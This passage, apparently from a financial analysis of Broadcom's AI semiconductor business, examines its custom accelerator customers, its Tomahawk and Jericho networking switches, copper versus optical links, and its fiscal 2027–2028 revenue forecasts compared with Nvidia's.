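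Meta is less of a financial risk to Broadcom than OpenAI because it can probably afford its chips. Tan said in September that Broadcom was arranging financing only for Anthropic and OpenAI, and that its other four XPU customers could pay for their own chips. TechSpot reported that Meta could spend up to $135 billion on AI in 2026. The main doubt about the 3 gigawatts is therefore whether Meta will want the chips.

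### The two customers Broadcom has not named

In June, Tan said the two remaining customers had placed purchase orders totalling $6 billion. Broadcom expected to start shipping to them in late 2026 and to ship more in 2027. At Rasgon's rate of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, the orders would cover about half a gigawatt. They equal about 5% of the AI revenue that Broadcom forecasts for fiscal 2027, though some deliveries will fall outside that year. The two customers could still cancel the orders.

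One of the two unnamed customers is probably the fifth XPU customer, which placed a $1 billion order in late 2025. When an analyst asked at the time whether this customer was OpenAI, Broadcom confirmed only that it was a real customer with a multi-year programme, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Dolphin Research's summary put delivery by the end of 2026. That fits the unnamed customers, whose shipments are due in late 2026, better than OpenAI, from which Broadcom expected little that year. If this is right, the two unnamed customers added about $5 billion of orders in six months.

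The evidence identifying the two unnamed customers is weak. According to TrendForce, CNBC called Fujitsu and ByteDance "likely" customers. Broadcom has confirmed neither, and TrendForce cites no order, filing or named source for them.

Tan's remarks fit ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, better than Fujitsu, a Japanese company known more for computers than for AI models. In June he described Broadcom's XPU customers as "pretty much all LLM developers", and ByteDance develops large language models and runs one of the world's biggest recommendation systems. But his description would also fit many other companies. The customers' identities matter because US export controls could restrict Broadcom's sales of advanced AI chips to ByteDance, but would be much less likely to restrict sales to Fujitsu.

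## Networking chips

The most important of Broadcom's networking chips are switches, which receive data from many machines and pass each piece on to the right one.

### Why accelerators exchange so much data

In a large training run, groups of chips process different examples in parallel, and each group calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups must combine their results before the next step so that they all continue with the same weights. If a model has 100 billion weights and each change takes up two bytes, the changes total 200 gigabytes per step, which would take two seconds to send once over a single link of 800 gigabits a second. The chips in a group share this load, but they repeat the exchange at every step, and the slowest transfer delays all of them. In inference, chips that hold different parts of a model exchange results for every word or part of a word in an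 answer.

Peter Del Vecchio, product manager for Broadcom's Tomahawk switch family, told Gazettabyte that ordinary data-centre networks rarely ran above 60–70% of their capacity. He called that unacceptable for AI, where operators want to use nearly all of it.

### Three distances

The best kind of switch depends on how far the data has to travel:

| Distance | What the network connects | Broadcom's switches |
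|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | accelerators in one rack or a few neighbouring racks | Tomahawk Ultra, Tomahawk 6, PCI Express switches |
| Scale-out | racks across a data centre | Tomahawk 6, later Tomahawk 7 |
| Between data centres | separate buildings or sites | Jericho 3 and Jericho 4 |

In a scale-up network, accelerators work together so closely that even tiny delays matter. The Tomahawk Ultra switch handles 51.2 terabits a second and delays data by 250 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), according to Broadcom (2025). It uses Ethernet, the standard technology of office and data-centre networks, which had a reputation for being slow and losing data under heavy load. To prevent losses, the switch resends damaged data, and a sender transmits only when the receiver has room. The switch can also combine the accelerators' results so that they don't have to.

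Broadcom announced the first shipments of Tomahawk Ultra in July 2025, but customers took more than a year to start using it widely. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's semiconductor business, said in September 2026 that deployment was starting that quarter, according to Statementdog.

PCI Express is the standard connection between the parts of a server, such as processors, accelerators and network cards. A PCI Express switch lets many of these parts communicate through one chip. Tan calls this "scaling in".

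Some XPUs do not need a scale-up switch from Broadcom. Google connects its TPUs in its own torus and Boardfly layouts, so the TPU, Broadcom's oldest XPU programme, probably adds little to sales of Tomahawk Ultra. Kawwas said other XPU customers were using Tomahawk 6 for scale-up and that some were moving to Tomahawk Ultra.

Tomahawk 6 is mainly a scale-out switch. It handles 102.4 terabits a second, and Broadcom (2026) announced on 12 March that it was in volume production. By September Broadcom had taped out Tomahawk 7, which doubles the speed again. Tomahawk 6 went from first samples to volume production in less than nine months. At that pace, and allowing a few months to make samples, Tomahawk 7 would reach volume production in the second half of 2027.

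Links between data centres have much longer delays. Light needs about half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through glass fibre, 2,000 times as long as data spends in a Tomahawk Ultra. Signals of congestion at the other end therefore reach the sender late, and the switches need space to store data in the meantime. Jericho also manages traffic differently from Tomahawk. In a Tomahawk network, the network card or accelerator at each end schedules data and spreads it over the available paths. Jericho switches do this themselves, so the equipment at the ends can be simpler. Del Vecchio said there was demand for both methods, and some operators also use Jericho inside a single data centre.

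### What doubling a switch's bandwidth saves

Suppose an operator wants a switch with 128 ports, each running at 800 gigabits a second. A single Tomahawk 6 is enough. Its predecessor, Tomahawk 5, has only 64 such ports, so the operator needs six of them:

- Four chips each use 32 ports for outside connections, which makes 128.
- Each of the four uses its other 32 ports to reach the rest of the group, which makes another 128.
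- Two more chips, with 64 ports each, join those 128 internal links.

Data then often has to pass through three chips instead of one. That is why a new switch chip can lower the cost per port even if it is much more expensive than the old one, as The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* explains.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole cluster. The Next Platform's example has 131,072 accelerators, each with one 200-gigabit link. Switches in the bottom tier connect to the accelerators, and the tiers above connect those switches to one another.

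| | Tomahawk 5 | Tomahawk 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ports per chip at 200 gigabits a second | 256 | 512 |
| Switches in the bottom tier | 1,024 | 512 |
| Switches in the middle tier | 1,024 | none |
| Switches in the top tier | 512 | 256 |
| Total | 2,560 | 768 |

The older chip requires 3.3 times as many switches and about 1.7 times as many optical parts. Del Vecchio told The Next Platform that optics use about 70% of a network's power. According to the article, the two-tier network cuts total power use by about half.

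This comparison is somewhat generous to Tomahawk 6, because large accelerators usually have more than one 200-gigabit link and operators can divide the bandwidth in different ways. OpenAI developed a method for this, called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), with Broadcom, Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Microsoft. It can split one 800-gigabit connection into eight 100-gigabit links on eight separate networks, as Converge Digest's *Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Redesigns Ethernet for 100,000-GPU AI Clusters* describes. At 100 gigabits, Tomahawk 5 also has 512 ports, so it needs only two tiers as well:

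- Tomahawk 5: 8 networks × 768 switches = 6,144
- Tomahawk 6: 4 networks × 768 switches = 3,072

With this design, the new chip cuts the number of switches by half rather than by 70%. That reduction is still large enough to give operators a good reason to want each new generation early.

Doubling the number of ports per switch also allows four times as many accelerators in a two-tier network, because the maximum cluster size grows with the square of the port count. On the September call, JPMorgan analyst Harlan Sur described Tomahawk 7 as having 200-gigabit SerDes. If so, it would have 1,024 ports at that speed and could connect about 524,000 accelerators in two tiers.

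### Copper or optics

Data can leave a switch as an electrical signal through copper or as light through glass fibre. A passive copper cable is cheap, uses no power of its own and has few parts that can fail. But electrical signals fade quickly at high speeds. Gazettabyte reported that Tomahawk 6 can drive passive copper cables up to 2 metres long. Optical links reach much further, but need lasers and other electronics to turn electrical signals into light and back.

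Broadcom wants customers to keep using copper inside the rack for as long as possible. According to MarketBeat, Tan said in June that the company's SerDes circuits, which run at 200 and 400 gigabits a second, made this possible. A 1.6-terabit connection takes eight lanes (separate data streams) at 200 gigabits but only four at 400, so faster SerDes can double the bandwidth without more cables. However, faster signals fade sooner. Tan also mentioned co-packaged copper, which attaches the cable right beside the chip so the signal doesn't weaken crossing the circuit board.

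Copper suits the way customers are building racks. Del Vecchio said they were supplying more power to each rack to fit in more accelerators, which lets copper connect a larger group. He said copper could also join two neighbouring racks.

Broadcom's arguments for copper and for very large scale-up groups conflict when a group spans more racks than copper cables can reach. Broadcom advertises that one Tomahawk 6 can connect 512 XPUs directly. OpenAI's Jalapeño systems have 64 chips in each rack, and at that density 512 chips would fill eight racks. A row of eight standard racks is nearly 5 metres long, so 2-metre copper cables from a switch in the middle would not reach the outer racks. A group that size needs either much denser racks or optical links.

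Most optical links today use pluggable transceivers, small modules at the edge of the switch. The electrical signal has to cross the circuit board to reach them. According to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia unveils photonics switches to scale AI networks with millions of GPUs*, Nvidia says the signal loses about 22 decibels on the way, leaving less than 1% of its power. Co-packaged optics converts the signal to light beside the switch chip, which cuts the loss to about 4 decibels and leaves about 40% of the power. Nvidia says this lowers consumption from about 30 watts per port to about 9. On a 64-port switch, that would save more than 1.3 kilowatts, which is more than the Tomahawk 6 chip itself uses (well below 1 kilowatt).

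Co-packaged optics may also make networks more reliable. Pluggable modules contain signal processors that tend to produce errors in bursts, which are harder to correct than scattered ones. Del Vecchio said there were signs that co-packaged links had brief failures much less often, though Broadcom and its customers were still investigating this when he spoke in 2025. But co-packaged optics are harder to repair than pluggable modules, because technicians can't easily replace a part inside the chip's package. Broadcom therefore keeps the lasers for Davisson, its co-packaged version of Tomahawk 6, in separate modules that technicians can replace.

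Broadcom can make money from either pluggable or co-packaged optics. It sells both lasers and the signal processors used in pluggable modules, and Kawwas said it was more than tripling its laser capacity year over year. Co-packaged optics would reduce demand for the signal processors but still need lasers, which Tan said were in short supply across the industry.

### Networking's share of AI revenue

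Networking brings in less revenue than XPUs, at higher margins. Its share of Broadcom's AI revenue varied considerably during fiscal 2026:

| Quarter of fiscal 2026 | AI revenue | Networking's share | Networking | XPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $8.4 billion | a third | $2.8 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Second | $10.8 billion | almost 40% | about $4.3 billion | about $6.5 billion |
| Third | $16.7 billion | 27% | $4.5 billion | $12.2 billion |

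Revenue from networking equipment rose slightly in the third quarter, but its share of the total fell because XPU revenue nearly doubled. Broadcom was delivering large numbers of Ironwood chips to Anthropic and Google.

Tan had predicted this fall. In June he attributed the 40% share to a favorable coincidence, since Broadcom was selling a lot of networking equipment for clusters without XPUs while its XPU customers were also buying more. He thought 40% was probably the maximum and expected about 30% in future. His September forecast of equal growth for networking and XPUs would keep the share near 27%. On the fiscal 2027 forecast of $115 billion, the difference between 27% and 30% is about $3.5 billion. At either share, networking would bring in more than Broadcom's entire AI business did in fiscal 2025.

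The parts Broadcom supplies for Google's racks under the Supply Assurance Agreement should contribute to this growth. Sales to other companies are less predictable because they depend partly on how many GPUs those companies buy and whose switches they choose.

### Sales to GPU clusters and competition from Nvidia

Ethernet is an open standard, so an operator can connect Nvidia GPUs through Broadcom's switches if the network cards support it. Kawwas said in September that almost all the large companies building XPUs with Broadcom were using Tomahawk 6, as were companies that did not use its XPUs. According to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, Sur had heard that Tomahawk 6 was almost sold out for the following year, but Kawwas did not confirm this.

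Broadcom's best opportunity in Nvidia clusters is scale-out. Within the rack, Nvidia connects its GPUs with its own NVLink technology and includes the switches in its systems. Kawwas also mentioned "some GPU clusters" that used Tomahawk chips for scale-up, but he didn't name the GPU maker. AMD seems more likely than Nvidia, since it has publicly endorsed both Tomahawk 6 and Tomahawk Ultra for its GPUs.

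OpenAI's training clusters show that operators can use switches with either Nvidia or Broadcom chips. According to *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, engineers adapted Nvidia's Spectrum switches for OpenAI's new network design and worked with Arista, a network equipment maker, to adapt switches with Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 chips. The Decoder's *OpenAI built a networking protocol with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA* reported that OpenAI uses the MRC protocol in all its largest supercomputers with Nvidia's GB200 systems. A shared design makes it easier for OpenAI to change suppliers, which helps Broadcom win orders in Nvidia clusters but also makes those orders easier to lose.

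Nvidia competes at every point in such a cluster. Besides NVLink, it sells network cards, Ethernet switches, and switches for InfiniBand, an older high-speed technology that Nvidia controls. The Next Platform attributes much of the interest in better Ethernet to large AI developers' wish to stop depending on InfiniBand.

Nvidia's closest equivalent to Tomahawk 6 is Spectrum-6, which also handles 102.4 terabits a second. In July 2026, Nvidia named Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Tesla among its first users. Nvidia argues that switches, cards and software designed together work better than parts chosen separately, and claims up to 1.6 times the performance of "off-the-shelf Ethernet". It did not name the equipment it used for comparison, so the claim is weak evidence of how Spectrum-6 compares with Tomahawk 6.

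Nvidia sells finished switches, while Broadcom sells chips to manufacturers such as Arista and Celestica. A large cloud company may prefer Broadcom if it wants to design its own switches or choose its own manufacturer, but a smaller buyer may find it simpler to order the whole network from Nvidia with its GPUs.

In June, Tan still described Tomahawk 6 as the only 100-terabit Ethernet switch on the market. IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026) reports that Cisco had announced a competing chip of the same speed in February. Tan may still have been right if Cisco had not yet delivered it. Nvidia's switch was reaching customers by July, about four months after Broadcom began volume production, while Broadcom had expected a lead of six months to a year. By September, Tan was saying only that Broadcom had been "first to market".

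Nvidia may already be ahead in co-packaged optics, although Tan said in June that Broadcom was the industry's "de facto standard." StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* reported in August that Nvidia's co-packaged Ethernet switch was in full production. Broadcom has more experience, since Davisson is its third generation of co-packaged switches, but it introduced Davisson as a sample for early customers and has not announced volume production.

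## The forecast of more than $100 billion in 2027

On 4 March 2026, a month before the notice about Google and Anthropic, Tan told analysts that Broadcom had "line of sight" to more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue in 2027. In June he said the forecast was for fiscal 2027, which runs from 2 November 2026 to 31 October 2027. By September he had given a more specific figure of about $115 billion.

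Like Broadcom's reported AI revenue, the forecast includes switch chips and optical signal processors as well as XPUs. If XPUs keep the 73% share they had in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, they will bring in about $84 billion of the $115 billion, and networking about $31 billion. At that share, XPU revenue would not pass $100 billion until fiscal 2028.

### Results and revisions

| Period | AI semiconductor revenue | Growth on the period before | Status |
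|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of fiscal 2026 | $8.4 billion | 29% | reported |
| Second quarter | $10.8 billion | 29% | reported |
| Third quarter | $16.7 billion | 54% | reported |
| Fourth quarter | $21.7 billion | 30% | guidance |
| Fiscal 2026 | $58 billion | 186% | guidance |
| Fiscal 2027 | about $115 billion | about 100% | outlook |
| Fiscal 2028 | $230 billion | 100% | outlook |

Broadcom is due to report its fourth quarter on 9 December 2026, so the table uses its September guidance for that quarter. Analysts' forecasts for the whole company's revenue averaged $34.9 billion, close to the guidance of $34.8 billion, according to 东方财富网's preview of the results, *一图展望丨博通Q4业绩周三盘后放榜* (2026).

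Broadcom raised its forecast for fiscal 2026 from $56 billion in June to $58 billion in September. In its June results, Broadcom (2026) had forecast $16.0 billion for the third quarter, which left $20.8 billion for the fourth. It then beat the third-quarter forecast by $0.7 billion and raised the fourth-quarter forecast by $0.9 billion.

Broadcom's September forecast for fiscal 2027 was only about 3% higher than Tan's June comments implied. In June, he still spoke of "in excess of $100 billion", but he also said that 2027 would be "in the range of 2x" 2026, according to MarketBeat's transcript. Doubling the 2026 figure of $56 billion gives $112 billion. The more significant September forecast was $230 billion for fiscal 2028.

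Tan gave both annual figures on the earnings call. Broadcom (2026) forecast only the next quarter in its results release that day. Amie Thuener, who had succeeded Spears as chief financial officer in June, said the company did not intend to update the annual figures every quarter.

The figures imply that the growth rate of AI revenue will slow sharply in fiscal 2027 and then nearly double in fiscal 2028. Four quarters at the guided fourth-quarter level would already give $87 billion, so steady growth of about 12% a quarter would be enough to reach $115 billion in fiscal 2027. Reaching $230 billion in fiscal 2028 would then take about 23% a quarter. Companies rarely expect this pattern while customers are asking for more, so either supply is limiting revenue in fiscal 2027 or Tan chose a low number.

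### Rebuilding the forecast from gigawatts

Broadcom's customers plan to take about 10 gigawatts of its chips in 2027. Multiplying this by the content per gigawatt, the dollars of Broadcom chips in each gigawatt, should give roughly the revenue forecast. On the June call, Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen recalled that Broadcom had previously spoken of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt:

- 10 gigawatts × $15 billion = $150 billion
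- 10 gigawatts × $20 billion = $200 billion
- $115 billion ÷ 10 gigawatts = $11.5 billion per gigawatt

The forecast is therefore between a quarter and two-fifths lower than an estimate based on gigawatts. Fiscal 2028 has the same gap, since Rasgon's count of about 20 gigawatts for that year also works out at $11.5 billion per gigawatt. The true gap is somewhat wider because part of the $115 billion comes from networking chips for clusters outside the 10 gigawatts.

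Tan's statements about content per gigawatt are hard to reconcile. In June he told Ben Reitzes of Melius Research that this content was "relatively stable". Each new chip costs more but also draws more power, so fewer fit into a gigawatt. A few minutes later he told Buchalter that "our content per gigawatt will increase" with each generation, as XPUs gain memory, pieces of silicon and built-in processor cores.

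Both answers can be right if chip prices rise only a little faster than power use. A chip that draws 50% more power leaves the dollar content per gigawatt unchanged if it costs 50% more, and raises it by a third if it costs twice as much.

Tan's answers on the September call were further apart. He first accepted Rasgon's figure of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt as proof that XPUs were cheap. When Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho later asked how the figure would change, Tan put it at $20 billion to $30 billion and expected it to stay there, according to Statementdog. At that level, 10 gigawatts would bring in $200 billion to $300 billion.

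Tan's higher range fits better with his claim that custom chips cost half as much as GPUs. Rasgon attributed roughly $40 billion per gigawatt to competitors. Half of that is $20 billion, while $11.5 billion is less than a third of the $40 billion. But the higher range fits the revenue forecast much worse.

### Late deliveries and the fiscal year

In June, Tan agreed with Rasgon that more of the 2027 shipments would come in the second half of the year. Broadcom will count sales from November and December 2027 in fiscal 2028, while fiscal 2027 includes the same two months of 2026, when sales should be lower.

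The steady growth rates above give an idea of the size of this effect. They put AI revenue at about $16 billion for the last two months of 2026 and about $27 billion for the last two months of 2027:

- $115 billion − $16 billion + $27 billion = $126 billion for calendar 2027
- $126 billion ÷ 10 gigawatts = $12.6 billion per gigawatt

The difference in calendars accounts for less than a third of the gap to $150 billion. Deliveries could be more concentrated at the end of the year than steady growth implies, but Broadcom would need about $51 billion of AI revenue in the last two months of 2027 to close the whole gap. That is more than twice what it forecast for its entire latest quarter.

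Even the smaller effect may not exist. In September, Tan described the gigawatts mostly as capacity that customers would deploy, and customers have to install Broadcom's chips before they can use them. If installation takes about two months, the chips that customers start using in calendar 2027 are roughly the ones Broadcom sells in fiscal 2027.

### Differences between customers

Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt depends on the customer. One XPU may need more memory than another, and some customers use more of Broadcom's switches. Buchalter noted that Broadcom had said the value varied by project.

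These differences can explain a low average only if the largest customers are at the low end. Anthropic accounts for half of the 10 gigawatts. If its chips brought Broadcom $20 billion per gigawatt, the bottom of Tan's September range, the forecast would already be too small:

- Anthropic: 5 gigawatts × $20 billion = $100 billion
- Google: at least $20 billion, on a literal reading of "multi-tens of billions"
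- together: at least $120 billion, with nothing yet for OpenAI, Meta, the two unnamed customers or GPU clusters

At $11.5 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic would spend about $58 billion and OpenAI about $15 billion. That would leave $42 billion for other customers, which fits Tan's statement about Google and his expectation that Anthropic will be the largest XPU customer. So either Broadcom will receive much less than $20 billion per gigawatt from Anthropic, or it will deliver much of the 5 gigawatts outside fiscal 2027.

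Anthropic's 2025 orders for $21 billion of complete Ironwood racks suggest the lower estimate of Broadcom's content per gigawatt. If those racks make up the gigawatt that Broadcom is delivering in 2026, Broadcom's chips in them must be worth less than $21 billion. The TPU 8i could be worth more per gigawatt than Ironwood, partly because it has 50% more main memory per chip and memory has become more expensive.

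More expensive memory raises content per gigawatt but adds no computing power and little profit. Broadcom's gross margin on semiconductors fell from about 70% in the second quarter to about 67% in the third, partly because XPUs contain more memory. Thuener expected company-wide gross margin to fall from 75% to 73% in the fourth quarter.

Tan told analysts to look at operating margin instead of gross margin, because operating margin also reflects research and administrative costs. Those costs are growing much more slowly than sales, and Broadcom expected an operating margin of about 66% in the fourth quarter, the same as a year earlier.

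### How cautious is the forecast?

Tan said in September that "we try to be conservative", and joked that analysts would turn whatever he told them into a bigger number. He also said the revenue forecast did not assume all the planned gigawatts. Customers wanted about 30 gigawatts over the two fiscal years, but Broadcom expected "somewhat less" to go into production.

He was confident that Broadcom would ship about $350 billion of AI chips in those two years, as CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) quotes him. (Statementdog's transcript has "won't ship", which must be an error, because he had just added $115 billion and $230 billion.) The exact sum is $345 billion. How many gigawatts it represents depends on the content per gigawatt:

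| Content per gigawatt | Gigawatts for $345 billion | Share of the planned 30 |
|---|---|---|
| $11.5 billion | 30 | 100% |
| $15 billion | 23 | 77% |
| $20 billion | about 17 | 58% |
| $30 billion | 11.5 | 38% |

"Somewhat less" fairly describes 23 gigawatts, but hardly 11.5, so the gap most likely exists because Broadcom earns about $15 billion per gigawatt and expects to deliver roughly three-quarters of what customers plan. For fiscal 2027, that would mean between 7 and 8 gigawatts instead of 10. Tan's figure of $20 billion to $30 billion fits worst with the other statements. He may have been thinking of later chips, or including what customers spend on other companies' products.

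Broadcom's quarterly AI forecasts have been slightly conservative, and its longer-term figures more so. AI revenue beat guidance by about 2% in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 and by about 4% in the third. In December 2025, Tan presented a backlog of $73 billion for the next 18 months as a kind of minimum. If Broadcom meets its fourth-quarter guidance and matches that quarter's sales in each of the next two, it will have sold $101 billion over those 18 months, 38% more than the backlog. However, a growing business's sales would normally exceed its backlog.

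Analysts can also be too optimistic. In June, Harlan Sur of JPMorgan asked whether Broadcom's backlog for the second half of fiscal 2026 and all of fiscal 2027 was "$200 billion or better". Tan did not confirm that figure, and Broadcom's September figures give about $153 billion of revenue for the same period.

Orders support strong growth. Broadcom booked more than $30 billion of AI orders in the second quarter, nearly three times what it shipped. Tan said Broadcom's view of future demand had extended from 2027 to 2028 within three months. But he said customers were ordering early because they plan far ahead, and that the dates they requested were partly aspirational. Customers still had to arrange power and other equipment before they could use the chips.

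### Wafers, memory and substrates

Tan said in September that demand for fiscal 2027 exceeded the $115 billion and that Broadcom would "work to improve supply". He named several parts that could run short:

- **Advanced wafers.** Other designers of accelerators compete with Broadcom for the same TSMC production lines.
- **HBM.** Most of it comes from three manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which also supply the makers of GPUs.
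- **Substrates.** A substrate is the small, finely wired board under a packaged chip, which connects it to the much coarser wiring of the circuit board. Large accelerators need large substrates with many layers.

A material used in substrates is also in short supply. Their core contains woven glass cloth, and large packages need a type called T-glass, which expands very little when heated. With ordinary glass, a large substrate can warp and break the connections to the chip. Most T-glass comes from one Japanese company, Nittobo, and building new glass furnaces takes years. A shortage of cloth can therefore delay an accelerator even if its processor and memory are ready.

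Broadcom is trying to ease the substrate shortage with a plant in Singapore that is due to start production in fiscal 2027. Tan said the plant would address "a key part" of the bottleneck. When Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked whether any XPU customer had decided to use it, Tan did not say. Broadcom's capital spending rose from $231 million in the second quarter to $532 million in the third, and it planned $1.4 billion for the fourth, partly for substrates and partly for its laser factories. A new plant needs time to reach full output, so this one will probably help more in fiscal 2028 than in 2027. It will still need T-glass if it makes the same kind of substrate.

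Broadcom's statements about how much supply it had secured changed during the year:

| Earnings call | Supply secured | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| March | through 2028 | – |
| June | 2026 and 2027 | "Working on 2028 and 2029" |
| September | enough for $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028 | demand beyond those amounts |

The June statement was weaker than the one in March, though Broadcom had probably not lost any supply. Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans had grown, so supply that covered the 2028 plan in March might no longer have covered it in June. Tan also did not say whether "secured" meant a binding contract, a reservation or a supplier's promise.

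Broadcom also seems to have had less room for extra orders by September, when customers wanted more than it could promise. In June, Timothy Arcuri of UBS had asked whether Broadcom could obtain more wafers and HBM if a customer wanted them, and Tan replied, "By and large, yes."

The $128 billion of purchase commitments that Broadcom had made by early May are the best public evidence for its claim. They can be compared with what $345 billion of AI chips would cost to make:

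- at the third-quarter semiconductor gross margin of 67%: 33% of $345 billion ≈ $114 billion
- at a gross margin of 60%: 40% of $345 billion = $138 billion

Broadcom's purchase commitments are roughly in line with the forecast, although they also cover other products. Broadcom is obliged to buy under these commitments, but some suppliers may not be obliged to deliver on time.

### Land, power and buildings

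To use the chips, customers also need a site, enough electricity and a finished building, which suppliers call "land, power and shell." Tan said in September that these determined when new computing capacity could go into use. Construction takes so long that Broadcom reviews each customer's sites before including their demand in its forecast. Customers also have to find ordinary memory for their servers, and Broadcom doesn't necessarily supply it.

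Because Broadcom records a sale when it transfers chips to a customer, it could meet its fiscal 2027 forecast even if some chips were in storage because the buildings for them weren't ready. But a customer with many unused chips would probably postpone its next delivery, which would reduce Broadcom's sales in fiscal 2028. Tan acknowledged this risk, saying that Broadcom sometimes wondered whether customers would deploy the chips on time even if it shipped them.

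On the same call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America also pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI often depend on cloud companies for land, power and buildings, and sometimes on businesses connected to Nvidia. Those companies may have their own views about which chips to install. Tan conceded that this was true in the short term, but he expected both developers to run their own data centres as soon as they could. If that takes longer than he expects, some of the gigawatts planned for Broadcom's chips could go to GPUs.

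Financing is another limit, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI. Goldman Sachs estimates that customers needing outside financing account for about 6.3 of the 10 gigawatts planned for 2027, and that their share could reach 75% in 2028, according to 东方财富网. The 6.3 gigawatts equal Anthropic's 5 plus OpenAI's 1.3. If revenue per gigawatt is the same for every customer, the two account for about $53 billion of the $84 billion of XPU revenue in fiscal 2027. Delaying one-fifth of their deliveries past the end of that year would reduce Broadcom's revenue for the year by about $11 billion, lowering the forecast to $104 billion. Google's reported cut in TPU orders, which came after the September forecast, would be a separate loss.

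Tan argued that the spending made sense because an AI developer could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt. At that rate, the 16 gigawatts he expects Anthropic to have by the end of 2028 would bring in $480 billion a year, about seven times Anthropic's revenue pace in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic will use part of its capacity for research, and it could pay for the chips with much less revenue than that. But the forecast for fiscal 2028 depends on Anthropic's sales continuing to grow very quickly, or on lenders continuing to expect that growth.

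## Broadcom's place among the suppliers of AI infrastructure

Most of the money spent on a data centre goes to other companies, even when the data centre is full of Broadcom's chips. The financing of Anthropic's first gigawatt roughly shows how a customer's spending is divided. Developers borrowed about $10.6 billion per gigawatt for the buildings, and investors lent $34.5 billion for the racks. The table is based on the assumptions that Broadcom's chips account for $15 billion of the racks' cost and that Broadcom keeps 67% of this as gross profit, the average for its semiconductors in the third quarter of fiscal 2026.

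| Who gets the money | Billions of dollars per gigawatt | Cents of each dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Builders and suppliers of power and cooling equipment | 10.6 | 24 |
| Makers and assemblers of the rest of the rack | 19.5 | 43 |
| TSMC, memory makers and Broadcom's other suppliers | 5.0 | 11 |
| Broadcom, as gross profit | 10.0 | 22 |

Developers usually put in some of their own money, so the buildings probably cost more than the loans. Electricity is an additional annual expense. Broadcom's gross profit would be 17 cents if its chips were worth only $11.5 billion per gigawatt, and 30 cents if they were worth $20 billion. The 43 cents for the rest of the rack is surprisingly high, because accelerators are normally the most expensive part. Google may receive some of that 43 cents for designing the TPU, or Broadcom's chips may be worth more than $15 billion.

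TSMC and the memory makers probably share most of the 11 cents, but Broadcom doesn't break down its product costs. The memory makers also sell the ordinary memory in the host computers, which adds to their share.

Nvidia seems to earn far more than Broadcom from each gigawatt. Stacy Rasgon put the revenue of Broadcom's competitors at about $40 billion per gigawatt. With that revenue and a 75% gross margin, Nvidia's gross profit would be about $30 billion per gigawatt, three times Broadcom's.

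### A fifth of Nvidia's size

NVIDIA (2026) reported $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 26 July, a week before Broadcom's third quarter ended. NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion for the next quarter. The 2025 figures below are calculated from the growth rates that the two companies published.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Broadcom's AI revenue | Broadcom's as a share of Nvidia's |
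|---|---|---|---|
| July/August 2025 | $41.0 billion | $5.2 billion | 13% |
| July/August 2026 | $89.0 billion | $16.7 billion | 19% |
| October/November 2026 | $107.6 billion | $21.7 billion (guidance) | 20% |

Broadcom is growing at a faster rate than Nvidia, but Nvidia is adding more revenue in dollars. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by $18.6 billion in a single quarter, more than Broadcom's AI revenue for its third quarter.

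The companies' forecasts suggest that Broadcom will keep pace with Nvidia in 2027 but not gain on it. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in its fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If Nvidia's revenue grows steadily to that level, its data-centre revenue will be about $600 billion in the twelve months closest to Broadcom's fiscal 2027. Broadcom's $115 billion in AI revenue would be 19% of that. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double again in fiscal 2028, which would raise that percentage unless Nvidia's revenue doubles too.

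The difference between Nvidia and Broadcom is smaller in gigawatts than in revenue. At $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's October quarter represents about 2.7 gigawatts. At $15 billion per gigawatt, Broadcom's guidance for the same months represents about 1.4 gigawatts, or about half as much. The true ratio is probably lower, because some of Broadcom's revenue comes from switches in GPU clusters.

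secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, shows who buys the GPUs. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion. AI clouds and industrial and other business customers bought the remaining $47.5 billion, 195% more than a year earlier. This implies that sales to hyperscalers grew by only about 71%, while Broadcom's guidance was for AI revenue to more than triple. Custom chips may therefore be taking a growing part of the largest companies' budgets. But some AI clouds rent their GPUs to the same big developers, so the two groups overlap.

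Those budgets are very large compared with Broadcom's sales. Meta alone could spend up to $135 billion on AI in 2026, more than twice the $58 billion that Broadcom expected from all its AI customers in fiscal 2026. Nvidia sold more than that to hyperscalers in one quarter.

### Falling gross margin, steady operating margin

Broadcom's gross margin fell during fiscal 2026, while its operating margin stayed between 66% and 68%. Research, sales and administrative expenses, which only the operating margin reflects, barely changed while revenue grew quickly, as Broadcom's adjusted figures show:

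| | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 (guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (billions) | $16.0 | $19.3 | $22.2 | $29.6 | $34.8 |
| Gross margin | 78.4% | 77.0% | 77.1% | 75.0% | 73% |
| Operating expenses (billions) | $2.0 | $2.0 | $2.2 | $2.1 | about $2.4 |
| Operating expenses as a share of revenue | 12.8% | 10.6% | 9.8% | 7.1% | 7% |
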